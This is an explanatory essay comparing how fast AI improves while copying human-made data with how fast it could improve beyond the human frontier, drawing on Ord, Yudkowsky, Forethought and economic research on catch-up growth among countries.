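# Catching Up with Human Ability and Going Beyond It: Two Rates of AI Progress

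## What is being compared

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know from things people have written. In a few years they went from producing shaky paragraphs to passing university exams and writing working software. Some researchers expect progress to continue at that pace well past the abilities of the best people. Others expect it to slow somewhere near human level, because copying an existing ability is easier than finding a new one. Which group is right affects how long the world would have between AI that matches people and AI that far surpasses them. It also depends on what "human level" and "slower" mean, since people use both terms loosely.

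### The two rates

A student can learn calculus in about a year, but the people who created it took far longer. Archimedes worked out areas under curves in the third century BC, Newton and Leibniz found general methods in the late seventeenth century, and mathematicians did not make those methods rigorous until the nineteenth. The student is faster because she has a textbook that leaves out the dead ends and a teacher who can spot her mistakes.

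The *catch-up rate* is how fast a learner, human or machine, improves while something better than it exists to copy. The *frontier-expansion rate* is how fast it improves once nothing better exists to copy. For most tasks, this happens at the *human frontier*, the best performance any person or group of people has reached. The *slowdown factor* is the catch-up rate divided by the frontier-expansion rate, with both measured on the same scale.

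Suppose the calculus course has twenty chapters, which the student covers in a year. Mathematicians took about two centuries to produce the same material, counting only from Newton to the rigorous version. That is about a tenth of a chapter a year, so the slowdown factor is about 200. A factor of 1 would mean no slowdown, and a factor below 1 would mean that progress sped up at the frontier. A learner that made no progress at the frontier would have an infinite factor.

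The figure of 200 is rough for three reasons that also apply to AI. First, it compares one student with a whole community of mathematicians, when it should compare her learning with her own later research. If she adds a hundredth of a chapter a year as a researcher, the factor is 2,000. Second, it assumes that a chapter of new mathematics is as much progress as a chapter of old mathematics, which may not be true. If each new chapter counts as ten old ones, the factor falls tenfold. Third, it doesn't account for resources. An AI developer usually has more chips and money each year, so a change in how fast its models improve reflects both reaching the frontier and the changing budget.

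### Where the learning signal comes from

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The information that gives each adjustment its direction is called the learning signal.

Much of that signal comes from human-made data. In *pretraining*, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explained in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, the model receives the first few words of a text and guesses the next one. The training procedure then changes the weights so that the word actually in the text, which in most cases a person wrote, would have been slightly more likely. Developers repeat this over trillions of words and then refine the result with what *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls "expert human examples and preferences". The model is like the student with her textbook. The signal is plentiful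 because every word of every document supplies a correction. Other people have already made the discoveries in these documents, but a proof that nobody has written down supplies no corrections.

The other source is the system's own attempts. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the system tries something, a person or a program scores the outcome, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Ord gives the example of a model that writes a long chain of reasoning about a hard maths or coding problem, where the developers reward the chains that end in the right answer. No human needs to have solved the problem, as long as there is some way to check the result. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, surpassed the best human players of the board game Go by playing against itself. The drawback is that a whole attempt, perhaps thousands of words long, may produce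 only one score, and if the system never solves a problem, there is no success to reward.

The distinction between catching up and going beyond only partly matches the one between imitation and RL. AlphaGo Zero reached beginner and then club strength through self-play, a form of RL, when it could have copied far better human players. Much RL on maths uses problems whose answers people already know, so a developer can spend heavily on RL and still be catching up.

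The balance between the two sources has shifted back and forth. Around 2019 the leading work towards general AI was on game-playing RL agents such as AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, as Ord recounts in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024). These agents outplayed the best people but could do little else. Language models displaced them and were, on Ord's guess in the 80,000 Hours interview, thousands of times more general than AlphaZero, which played three board games. But they learned from text at the human level, and Ord's case for a slowdown starts from that fact. With reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, developers then added large amounts of RL to pretraining. Silver, a key developer of AlphaGo, and Sutton, who devised several of the basic algorithms of RL, divide this history into eras of simulation, human data and experience, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon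 Us?* They expect agents to become superhuman by learning mostly from experience.

### Which human level

"Human level" can mean the level of the average person, of the best individual, or of everything people have collectively worked out. These levels differ greatly in calculus. Most adults cannot differentiate a function. A leading expert can do far more, but has read only a small part of what mathematicians have published on the subject.

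Ord notes that people use terms such as "human level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean different things, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. AGI often means AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets the bar lower, at roughly the median person. It defines superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, also set his bar above an entire research community, as Ord points out in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

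The choice of label changes the argument because an AI that has passed the median person still has better work to copy until it reaches the level of tens of thousands of experts working together. If AI improves quickly across that wide range, it will have gone "beyond human level" in the DeepMind report's sense, but this won't be evidence of how fast it can advance at the frontier.

One model can be both above and below "human level", depending on how human performance is measured. FrontierMath, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of mathematics problems that range from upper-undergraduate level to questions that challenge Fields Medal winners. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which eight teams, made up of about forty exceptional undergraduates and specialists, attempted 23 of the problems. They had four and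 a half hours and internet access. The teams solved 19% on average, while OpenAI's o4-mini, then among the best models on the test, solved 22%. But the teams' combined score, which counts every problem that at least one team solved, was about 35%, and o4-mini solved nothing that all eight teams had missed.

o4-mini scored slightly higher than the average team of strong mathematicians, and surely far higher than the average person would have, though nobody tested that. It scored lower than the eight teams combined, and those teams are a tiny sample of the world's mathematicians. The comparison is imperfect because pooling gave the humans eight tries at each problem against the model's one, while no single team had specialists in every field covered. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score on these questions would be between 20% and 30%, a range that includes o4-mini's score. Newer models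 have scored well above all these figures, but a single score can still be above one human baseline and below another.

For the slowdown factor, the relevant level is the one at which a model has nothing better left to copy. This can be higher than the level of the best individual, because a model trained on the writings of every specialist can match each of them in their own field and so know more than any one of them. Epoch AI says that AI systems already know far more mathematics than the most knowledgeable human mathematician. For skill at a single hard problem, however, the best recorded solution may come from one person or a small group.

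The limit of human ability also moves. Genewein and colleagues point out that technology, education and textbooks make people more capable, which shifts any bar set relative to human performance. A calculus student today can find in minutes areas that a Greek geometer would have had to work hard to find. Genewein and colleagues therefore define superintelligence relative to human experts with the technology of a particular year. Without a fixed date, people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first building one.

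### What "slower" can mean

Progress might slow in the sense that a system gains fewer points a year on some scale of ability. It might slow in the sense that each point takes more computing power, or *compute*. Or each point might cost more money. Any of these can happen without the other two. Take an invented AI developer and three different ways its second year could go:

| | Points gained | Compute used | Price per unit | Compute per point | Money per point |
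|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 100 units | $1m | 10 units | $10m |
| Year 2, if it halves its programme | 5 | 50 units | $1m | 10 units | $10m |
| Year 2, if gains get harder but chips get cheaper | 10 | 400 units | $0.25m | 40 units | $10m |
| Year 2, if chips run short | 10 | 100 units | $2m | 10 units | $20m |

If the developer halves its programme, progress per year halves, even though each point is no harder to gain than before. If gains get harder while chips get cheaper, each point can take four times as much compute with no change in progress per year or the cost per point. If chips run short, only the cost per point rises.

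Repeated attempts at a benchmark provide a real example of rising compute per point. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on the first three tiers of FrontierMath and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A second attempt raised the number of solved problems from 85 to 101, a gain of 16 for one extra pass through the test. Going from 16 attempts to 32 raised it from 130 to 134, a gain of four for 16 extra passes. Each additional problem then took 64 times as much compute. These results are for one finished model, so they don't directly show how fast the next model will improve.

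Yearly progress can stay steady despite steep rises of this kind because the supply of compute has grown quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Multiplying these gives a little over elevenfold annual growth in *effective compute*, which is computing power times the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They round this down to tenfold and stress how uncertain it is.

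Suppose that each step on some scale takes ten times the effective compute of the step before. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers climb one step a year, and a chart of ability against time is a straight line. That growth depends partly on spending per step rising 2.5-fold a year. If investors then hold budgets flat, hardware and algorithms alone give growth of about 4.5-fold a year, and a step takes around eighteen months. The line becomes less steep at that point, even if the models are nowhere near the human frontier. Anyone who attributes such a slowdown to the frontier has to rule out a change in budgets first.

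"Money per point" depends on which point is meant. The price of running a model that reaches a fixed score has fallen five- to thirteenfold a year in the estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite. An old score can therefore become cheap to reach while the next new one becomes more expensive.

A scale with a maximum score can also make progress appear to slow. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues for diminishing returns because annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But as models approach 100% on an exam, their gains have to shrink however fast their abilities are improving, so the figures are weak evidence of a wider slowdown. Scales without a maximum avoid this problem, such as the Elo rating in chess, where the difference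 between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number and which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Even on these scales, a point near the top may not represent the same amount of ability as a point lower down.

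## The argument for a slowdown at human level

### A narrow range, quickly crossed

The argument for a slowdown is a response to an older prediction that AI would pass quickly through the range of human ability because nothing about that range is special. Ord attributes the prediction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky illustrated the idea behind it in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay from May 2008. He wrote that people deal socially only with other people, so their scale of intelligence runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own scale extends far to the right of Einstein, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two side by side.

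Yudkowsky's main evidence is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks that any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". The difference between a chimpanzee's brain and either of theirs is far larger. He also thinks that minds could be much more intelligent than Einstein's. Evolution shaped the human brain for hunting deer and arguing over food, and people still need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky concedes that his own examples of minds far above Einstein's come from science fiction, which is not evidence.

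The essay discusses how wide the human range is but doesn't estimate how fast AI would cross it. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, extends the argument to speed. If the two brains are close in design, moving an AI from one level to the other should take little work, and progress around human level will look very fast. For example, if AI climbs ten units a year on some scale and the human range covers one unit, AI crosses the range in about five weeks, or less if it is accelerating.

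This reasoning assumes that the human range is narrow on the scale of AI progress and that AI improves at a constant speed within that range.

AI Impacts disputes that the range of human ability is narrow. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. The history of game-playing programs is stronger evidence. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion. Go programs needed around 25 years to cover most of the distance from beginner to top professional. A checkers program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and about forty years later, in 1994, a program beat the second-highest-rated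 player ever. These are all board games, and AI Impacts grants that general intelligence may behave differently.

The anatomical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Breaking a random part makes most machines worse, even those that were hard to design. Harmful mutations could likewise explain much of the difference between an ordinary mind and Einstein's. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* concludes that, if so, the similarity of the two brains does not show that designing a genius is about as easy as designing an idiot.

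Two brains with similar designs can differ greatly in what they achieve, so whether the human range is "narrow" depends on what the scale measures. For forecasting AI, the useful scale is the work it takes to improve the system. Board games suggest that the human range is wide on that scale, yet language models crossed a good part of it within a few years. Ord's reply to Yudkowsky offers a possible explanation for why they were faster than the game programs.

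### Ord's reply

Ord disputes the assumption of constant speed. In his February 2024 talk, he said that language models had been improving even faster than in Yudkowsky's picture. But he argued that the human range is special for these models because people at that level wrote all the text the models learn from.

Ord contrasts three curves of ability over time. Yudkowsky's curve is already so steep when it reaches the range of human abilities that it soon rises above it. The language-model curve rises even faster, because training on human writing pulls it up towards that range, and then it may plateau. In the third, people move to new kinds of training and ability keeps improving, but it returns to a slower rate. He calls the resulting bend a "kink".

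A plateau would still leave AI ahead of people in breadth of knowledge and speed of writing. Ord claims that without some new approach, AI might not exceed the best humans in each area.

The boost from training on human text is also hard to repeat. Ord estimates the training text at something like a trillion words, not too far from all the text ever written. A developer can move only once from using a small part of human writing to using most of it. After that, more data of the same kind has to come from people, who write new text slowly, or from machines, whose output is not an independent record of what people know.

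Ord gave no figures for the fast or slow speed, and he said only that models "may" plateau. He spoke before reasoning models such as o1 appeared, so his "new kinds of training" were a guess about the future.

### Copying and discovery

A commenter on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh's 3rd Podcast With Tyler Cowen* argued that AI will have a "soft cap" at roughly human ability, beyond which progress will be much harder. The commenter argued that people have the same cap because copying an ability, such as calculus, is much easier than discovering it. Economists describe a similar pattern in which poor countries grow faster than rich ones by adopting existing technology.

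The commenter also proposed a mechanism for the slowdown. People have sampled the world in many ways and compressed the results into language, so a model trained on text gets much of its knowledge without having to gather it. To go further, the model has to sample the world itself, and it learns less from each observation. As evidence, the commenter pointed to the effort AI companies put into obtaining human text when they could train their models on random video, audio and radio signals instead. If human language already captured nearly all of reality, people would have discovered almost every possible ability, and the cap would be hard instead of soft.

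The argument is more convincing for some subjects than for others. A biologist who wants to know what a new drug does has to test it and wait for the results, while a mathematician can prove a new theorem from known axioms without observing anything. In mathematics and much of programming, going beyond existing text takes more thinking, which gets cheaper as computing does, but cheaper computing does little to lower the cost of a clinical trial.

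Another reader objected that a company could avoid the cap by running a thousand copies of an AI that imitates brilliant AI researchers. The commenter agreed that this would work in theory, and that AI would probably "totally eclipse human ability" at some point. But a thousand copies cost far more than one, and the company would have to keep running them to keep gaining new abilities. Adding researchers would also help less if experimental data were scarce.

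A different commenter made the comparison in the discussion of *Why I am not an AI extinction cautionista*, a LessWrong post written after GPT-4's release in 2023. The post suggested that going beyond the top 0.1% of human intelligence might take some undiscovered "secret sauce", without which AI would emulate people and never discover new mathematics or physics. The commenter thought it more likely that passing the best humans would take more expensive data than catching up with them. Because models were "essentially kickstarting from human data", the commenter expected progress to be rapid until they reached the frontier and harder afterwards.

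But this commenter did not expect the effect to slow AI greatly, because AI would speed up the growth of data and computing power at roughly the same time as it became harder to make AI smarter. The "soft cap" commenter expected the cap to slow things down "by a lot". Both accept that copying is easier than discovery, but they disagree about whether AI's help will come early enough, and be large enough, to make up for the difference.

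### Four premises

Put together, these versions give an argument with four premises:

1. The recent speed of AI progress came largely from copying what people can already do.
2. Copying yields little above the level of its source.
3. Other ways of improving are slower.
4. Nothing else speeds up enough to compensate.

If all four are true, progress slows once AI reaches the human frontier.

The claim about recent speed would be false if AI had made most of its gains by practising on problems whose solutions people had not supplied. Growth in computing power doesn't by itself refute the claim, because developers used much of that power to train AI on human text. There is also some evidence for the claim. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls it quite plausible that better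 data explains a large part of the gains usually credited to better algorithms. Developers first improved their data by filtering out poor text, and more recently they have turned to experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. The start-up Mechanize makes RL exercises from software that people have already written, so even this RL is a form of catching up with human ability.

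The *human-data ceiling* is the highest level a model can reach by training on human work alone, if there is a limit. Ord's argument places it near the level of the best people in each field. It could be higher, for instance if a model that predicts people well enough can work out what someone wiser than all of them would write.

The premise about other methods would be false if, at equal cost, RL or some method not yet invented improved models beyond the human frontier as fast as copying had improved them below it. Forethought gives a reason to expect slower progress above that frontier. Below the level of top experts, a developer can get good data from people and from things they have made. Above that level, no such data exists, and an AI has to spend scarce computing power working out demonstrations better than any it has seen. On the other hand, it is easier to set a hard problem and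 check the answer than to solve it. Forethought says that human experts already build exercises that teach models more than the experts could demonstrate, and game-playing programs have passed the best humans by self-play.

This premise depends partly on the claim about recent speed. If methods other than copying produced most of the progress so far, they can hardly be much slower than copying, unless they become less effective near the frontier.

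The last premise would be false if money, chips or research effort grew fast enough to offset the added difficulty. The main candidate for such growth is AI that does AI research. Here, too, Forethought describes an obstacle, which it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design they are built on, from millions of human-written tutorials, forum answers and programs. When AI invents a replacement, that material will not exist, and one AI-written paper would be too little for a system that needs many examples to learn anything. AI could therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on its own inventions. It could generate millions of examples of the new technique in use, but that takes time and computing power.

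In a hypothetical example, a system gains ten points a year before it reaches human level, some from copying humans and some from other methods. After that, developers shift resources away from the methods that have stopped working.

| | Copying, before | Other methods, before | Copying, after | Other methods, after | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
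| Copying supplied little of the earlier speed | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Copying still works above its source | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Other methods turn out as fast as copying | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Faster-growing inputs multiply other methods by 2.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Nothing works above human level | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

Even a partly false premise could change the result. For example, if copying still added two points a year above the level of its source and other methods added four, the slowdown factor would fall from 2.5 to about 1.7.

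### Plateau or kink

The bottom row of the table is the strong conclusion, a plateau at human level. It requires that neither copying nor any other method yield anything above that level. The "secret sauce" passage contains a claim of this kind about discoveries in science and mathematics. A plateau on a given task is fairly easy to refute, since one system that keeps improving after passing the best humans is enough. It is harder to establish, because performance that has been flat for two years may improve again with the next method.

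The weak conclusion is that progress has a kink, a slowdown at human level, which only requires other methods to be slower than copying was. A program that beats every human at some task doesn't refute this. The test is whether the program improved more slowly after passing human level than before, taking spending and computing power into account. The kink may also come at different times in different fields, because the best human work is plentiful and public in some and scarce in others. An average over many tasks could therefore bend gradually even if each task's curve bent sharply.

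A kink may not appear on a chart if other advances make up for it. Forethought argues that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. Without the fourth premise, the argument supports only this hidden slowdown, in which AI improves less than it would with an endless supply of better work to copy. That could still matter for forecasts based on past trends, because the techniques that made up for the shortage in 2025 may not have equally good successors.

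A kink also doesn't rule out acceleration afterwards. Forethought considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips. Forethought expects the loss of human data to slow every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they need 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 to 31.5 months, but each improvement still takes half as long as the one before.

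Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of such an explosion. This is a judgement, based partly on the fact that training data in many fields has already been approaching the level of top experts. Forethought finds it plausible that software progress in those fields has not slowed. If so, the slowdown at human level is probably small.

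## Catch-up growth among countries

When South Korea industrialised in the 1960s, it could copy existing technologies such as steelmaking and the container ship. Its income per head grew by more than 6% a year for 29 years, according to *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014). Advanced economies, which have less to copy, average about 1.5% (Eichengreen, 2011). The argument that AI progress will slow at human level is similar, with AI learning from people as poorer countries learn from rich ones, so the record of economic growth is one way to check it.

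### Why followers can outgrow leaders

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the mid-twentieth century that countries that develop late can grow faster than the pioneers did. Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2011) list the advantages in *When Fast Growing Economies Slow Down*. A late developer can import know-how, move underemployed farm workers into factories that use it, and pay for the investment with the savings of a young workforce. These advantages run out as the country uses up its supply of spare farm workers and gets close to the technological frontier, where it has to start innovating for itself. Backwardness alone was never enough for fast growth, and Gerschenkron also stressed state policy and high investment.

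Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, turned the idea into an equation. They started from the observation that American farmers with more schooling adopted new methods earlier, because they could judge what they read in farm journals, while less educated farmers sensibly waited until someone they knew had succeeded with them. In the model, a country each year closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its own technology and the best available, and education raises that fraction. The model leaves out the country's own inventions, which Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) include in their version in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*.

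Call the follower's technology A and the frontier T. In a year, the follower's own innovation adds a fraction g of what it already has, or gA. Copying adds a fraction c of what it lacks, or c(T − A). Dividing the total by A gives the follower's growth rate:

growth = g + c(T/A − 1)

A country with a quarter of the frontier's technology lacks three times as much as it has. If it copies 2% of the missing technology in a year, its stock grows by 6%. Its own innovation adds another 2%, for total growth of 8%. The table repeats this calculation for other distances from the frontier, with g and c both at 2%.

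| Follower's technology as a share of the frontier | Growth from copying | Growth from own innovation | Total growth | Slowdown factor, measured from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| 25% | 6% | 2% | 8% | 4 |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| 75% | 0.7% | 2% | 2.7% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 1 |

A country's growth slows gradually, starting while it is still far behind the frontier. Its growth rate halves as it moves from a quarter of the frontier to half, where it still has as much left to copy as it has already learnt. If the frontier advances by 2% a year, the country needs about 20 years to get from a quarter to half and another 35 to reach three quarters, and it never fully catches up.

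In this model the slowdown factor equals 1 + (c/g)(T/A − 1), so it depends on how fast the follower copies compared with how fast it innovates, and on where measurement starts. When c = g, for example, the same country has a factor of 10 if measurement starts at a tenth of the frontier, but 2 if it starts at half. Anyone who quotes a slowdown factor for AI therefore has to give the starting point too.

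A follower that innovates more slowly than the leader stays behind permanently. Suppose the frontier advances by 2% a year and the follower's own innovation adds only 1%. When the follower is at two thirds of the frontier, copying adds the other 1%, so it stays at two thirds and grows as fast as the leader. A country with no innovation of its own, as in Nelson and Phelps's model, settles at half the frontier.

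In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1997) attribute the followers' slowdown to the cost of copying, which is lower than the cost of innovation "over some range" but tends to rise. In Benhabib and Spiegel's account of the model, the cost of copying one more product depends on the share of the leader's products that the follower already makes. The cost would rise with that share if countries copied the easiest products first.

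The best way to run an economy may also change as it catches up. Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006) argue in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* that picking the most able managers and firms matters more for innovation than for adoption. A country far from the frontier can do well by keeping its existing firms and investing as much as possible. Closer to the frontier, it has to let better firms replace them. In their model, subsidies and limits on competition can help during the investment phase, but they can also trap a country in it, so that it never reaches the frontier. *Creative Destruction, Distance to Frontier, and Economic Development* reaches a similar result with a later model fitted to data on Indian and American firms, in which industrial policy that favours the more productive firms can help a poor country but harm one near the frontier.

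### What happened to the fast growers

Pritchett and Summers list 28 episodes since the 1950s in which a country's income per head grew by more than 6% a year. These are some of the best known:

| Country | Period of fast growth | Growth per head, per year | Growth in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| South Korea | 1962–1982 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–1991 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
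| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Singapore | 1968–1980 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| China | 1977–1991 | 7.6% | 8.6% (to 2010) |

Japan looks much like the model. It grew very fast, then its growth fell by 6.6 percentage points around 1970 and by another 3.5 around 1992, according to Eichengreen and colleagues. South Korea and China fit less well because both sped up when they had less left to copy than before, which the formula rules out if g and c are constant. Better schooling or better policy could have raised c as the gap narrowed, but the model is hard to test if c can change whenever needed to fit the data. The dates of the slowdowns are also uncertain. Eichengreen and colleagues put South Korea's in 1997, just before its financial crisis, though its growth had already been slowing gradually for several years.

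Eichengreen and colleagues studied the income level at which fast-growing countries slow down. They looked for countries whose growth had averaged at least 3.5% a year for seven years and then fell by at least two percentage points over the next seven. They left out countries with incomes below $10,000 a head in 2005 prices, and their averages exclude oil exporters. The typical slowdown came at about $16,700 a head, with growth falling from 5.6% to 2.1% a year. In a separate statistical analysis, the risk of a slowdown peaked when a country's income per head reached 58% of the leading country's.

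The slowdown comes early, as the model predicts, but it is steeper than the model predicts. With g and c at 2%, the formula has growth falling smoothly to about 3.4% at 58% of the frontier, still well above the leader's rate. Part of the steepness comes from the method, which counts only drops of at least two percentage points between one seven-year period and the next and so misses countries whose growth fades slowly enough. The $10,000 cut-off also raises the average income at which slowdowns occur. When Eichengreen and colleagues lowered it to $7,500, the average fell to about $15,100. Their follow-up, *Growth Slowdowns Redux*, found two clusters of slowdowns, at $10,000–11,000 and at $15,000–16,000, and concluded that growth may decelerate in steps.

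Pritchett and Summers doubt that closeness to the frontier explains much of this, and think most of it is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Countries' growth rates in one decade explain only 6% to 13% of the differences in their growth rates in the next. Of the 28 episodes of very fast growth, 21 had ended by 2010, and 19 of those were followed by slower growth. The median growth rate afterwards was 2.1% a year, about the world average. Brazil grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years, although it still had much to copy from richer countries.

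They also compared the two explanations directly. For a country with China's income in 2011 but average growth, they put the chance of a slowdown at 4.5%. Raising its income to $20,000 per person increased the chance to 5.7%, while giving it China's growth rate instead increased it to 14.4%. So a country's growth rate affected its chance of a slowdown much more than its income did. Similarly, if AI progress slows after several exceptional years, the slowdown alone is weak evidence that models have run out of human work to copy.

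Growth at the frontier has been much steadier. Pritchett and Summers projected Denmark's income forward from 1910 at 1.9% a year, the country's average growth rate from 1890 to 1916, and came within about $300 of its actual 2010 income of $23,500. They warn against reading too much into this. Denmark was already growing at close to the average rate, so it had no unusually fast growth to lose, and a country counts as a leader partly because its growth held up.

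### Do poor countries catch up at all?

For most of modern history, poor countries as a group did not grow faster than rich ones, as they should have if copying were always easier than inventing. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) cites an estimate that the ratio between the richest and poorest countries' incomes grew fivefold from 1870 to 1990. In the paper's own data, incomes diverged by 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995, then converged by 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015, a rate that would halve a gap in about a century. Growth had sped up in poor countries, but it had also slowed in rich ones, which narrows the gap without any extra copying.

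Even this modest finding is disputed. In *Converging to Converge?*, Acemoglu and Molina reanalysed the data and concluded that the finding depends on leaving out country fixed effects, which adjust for each country's lasting characteristics. Kremer and colleagues reply that these adjustments remove exactly the differences that a study of convergence should measure. They also report that Johnson and Papageorgiou found no convergence when they measured from a fixed start in 1960.

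The evidence for convergence is better among countries with similar schooling, policies and institutions. Economists usually put the rate there at about 2% a year, which closes half of a gap in 35 years. Kremer and colleagues also cite a study by Dani Rodrik, which found that manufacturing industries in poor countries caught up with those in rich ones even though whole economies did not. A country therefore gains little from having something better to copy if it cannot absorb it, and some parts of an economy absorb it much faster than others.

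Benhabib and Spiegel tried to find out how much schooling a country needs before it can absorb foreign technology. They compared the standard formula with a variant in which copying becomes harder when the leader is very far ahead:

growth = g + c(1 − A/T)

In this variant, growth can never exceed g + c, which is 4% in the example above, however backward the country is. A country whose g and c are both very low keeps falling further behind. Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured this variant. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that in 1960 a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult to keep up with American productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel acknowledge that this is not a formal test, since they used the same data to set the threshold.

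A rough check on two countries also shows that the standard formula fails for countries far behind the leader. In 2007 China's income per head was about 20% of America's. If we use income as a stand-in for technology and keep g and c at 2%, the formula gives China growth of 10% a year, close to the 9.3% it averaged over the previous decade. India's income per head was about 8% of America's. The formula gives it growth of 24% a year, but it grew by about 6%.

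Language models may also have had a threshold, a size they had to reach before they could make use of human writing. A very small model can be trained on the same textbooks as a large one and still not learn calculus. If so, models improved fastest after they passed the threshold, and a measurement that starts in those years will give a larger slowdown factor than one that starts earlier.

### Copying or accumulation

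Countries can also grow fast by adding inputs rather than by copying. The economist Alwyn Young argued in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995) that Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew largely this way. A larger share of their people went to work, schooling improved, workers moved into manufacturing, and the share of income invested rose everywhere except Hong Kong. After accounting for these changes, Young found that their productivity growth was similar to that of many less celebrated economies.

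Benhabib and Spiegel found that the East Asian economies were at or near the top of the world for productivity growth from 1960 to 1995. Their result differs from Young's partly because they measured labour by population. When more of the population takes jobs, their method, unlike Young's, counts the extra output as higher productivity.

Before the slowdowns that Eichengreen and colleagues identified, added capital, labour and schooling together contributed about 3.7 percentage points of annual growth in total output. Productivity, the part of growth that added inputs do not explain, contributed 3.0 points. Afterwards, the inputs still contributed about 3.2 points, but productivity contributed only 0.1. Young's point holds for the fast years, when inputs supplied more than half of the growth, but about 85% of the slowdown came from slower productivity growth.

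The obvious counterpart in AI is the growth of compute. By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, a little over half of the proportional growth in effective compute comes from more physical computing power, and the rest comes from better algorithms. One could object, as Young did about East Asia, that AI has improved mainly because developers kept buying more chips. In that case, a slowdown could simply reflect tighter budgets. Investment in hardware can't grow at the recent rate for very long. If it rose 2.5-fold a year for another five years, it would be almost a hundred times as large.

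This objection separates accumulation from copying too sharply. A country that buys a foreign machine tool adds to its capital and acquires a foreign technology in the same purchase. Developers likewise did both when they bought chips to train models on human text. The figures from Eichengreen and colleagues suggest a better question for AI, which is whether each additional unit of compute yields less improvement once there is little human work left to learn from. If so, a developer's progress could slow even while it kept doubling its compute.

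### Term by term

The formula carries over to AI with these substitutions:

| Term | Among countries | For AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The follower's technology | A model's ability in some field | A model often passes T, while a country rarely does |
| T | The leading country's technology | The human frontier | The human frontier barely moves at the speed of AI progress |
| c | Speed of adopting foreign methods | Speed of learning from human-made data | Schooling and institutions limit countries, while compute and the supply of data limit AI |
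| g | The follower's own innovation | Improvement by other means, such as RL | AI that can do research could raise its own g |

The mapping works best for the copying term. In both cases the gain from copying shrinks as the gap closes, and learners use up a resource that they can use only once, such as spare farm labour for countries or unused human text for AI developers. Developers' growing use of RL also parallels the change of strategy that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. But many causes of national slowdowns have no counterpart in AI. Eichengreen and colleagues found slowdowns more likely in countries with ageing populations or undervalued currencies. The average fall from 5.6% to 2.1%, a factor of about 2.7, includes the effects of such problems, so using it as a forecast for AI would be a mistake.

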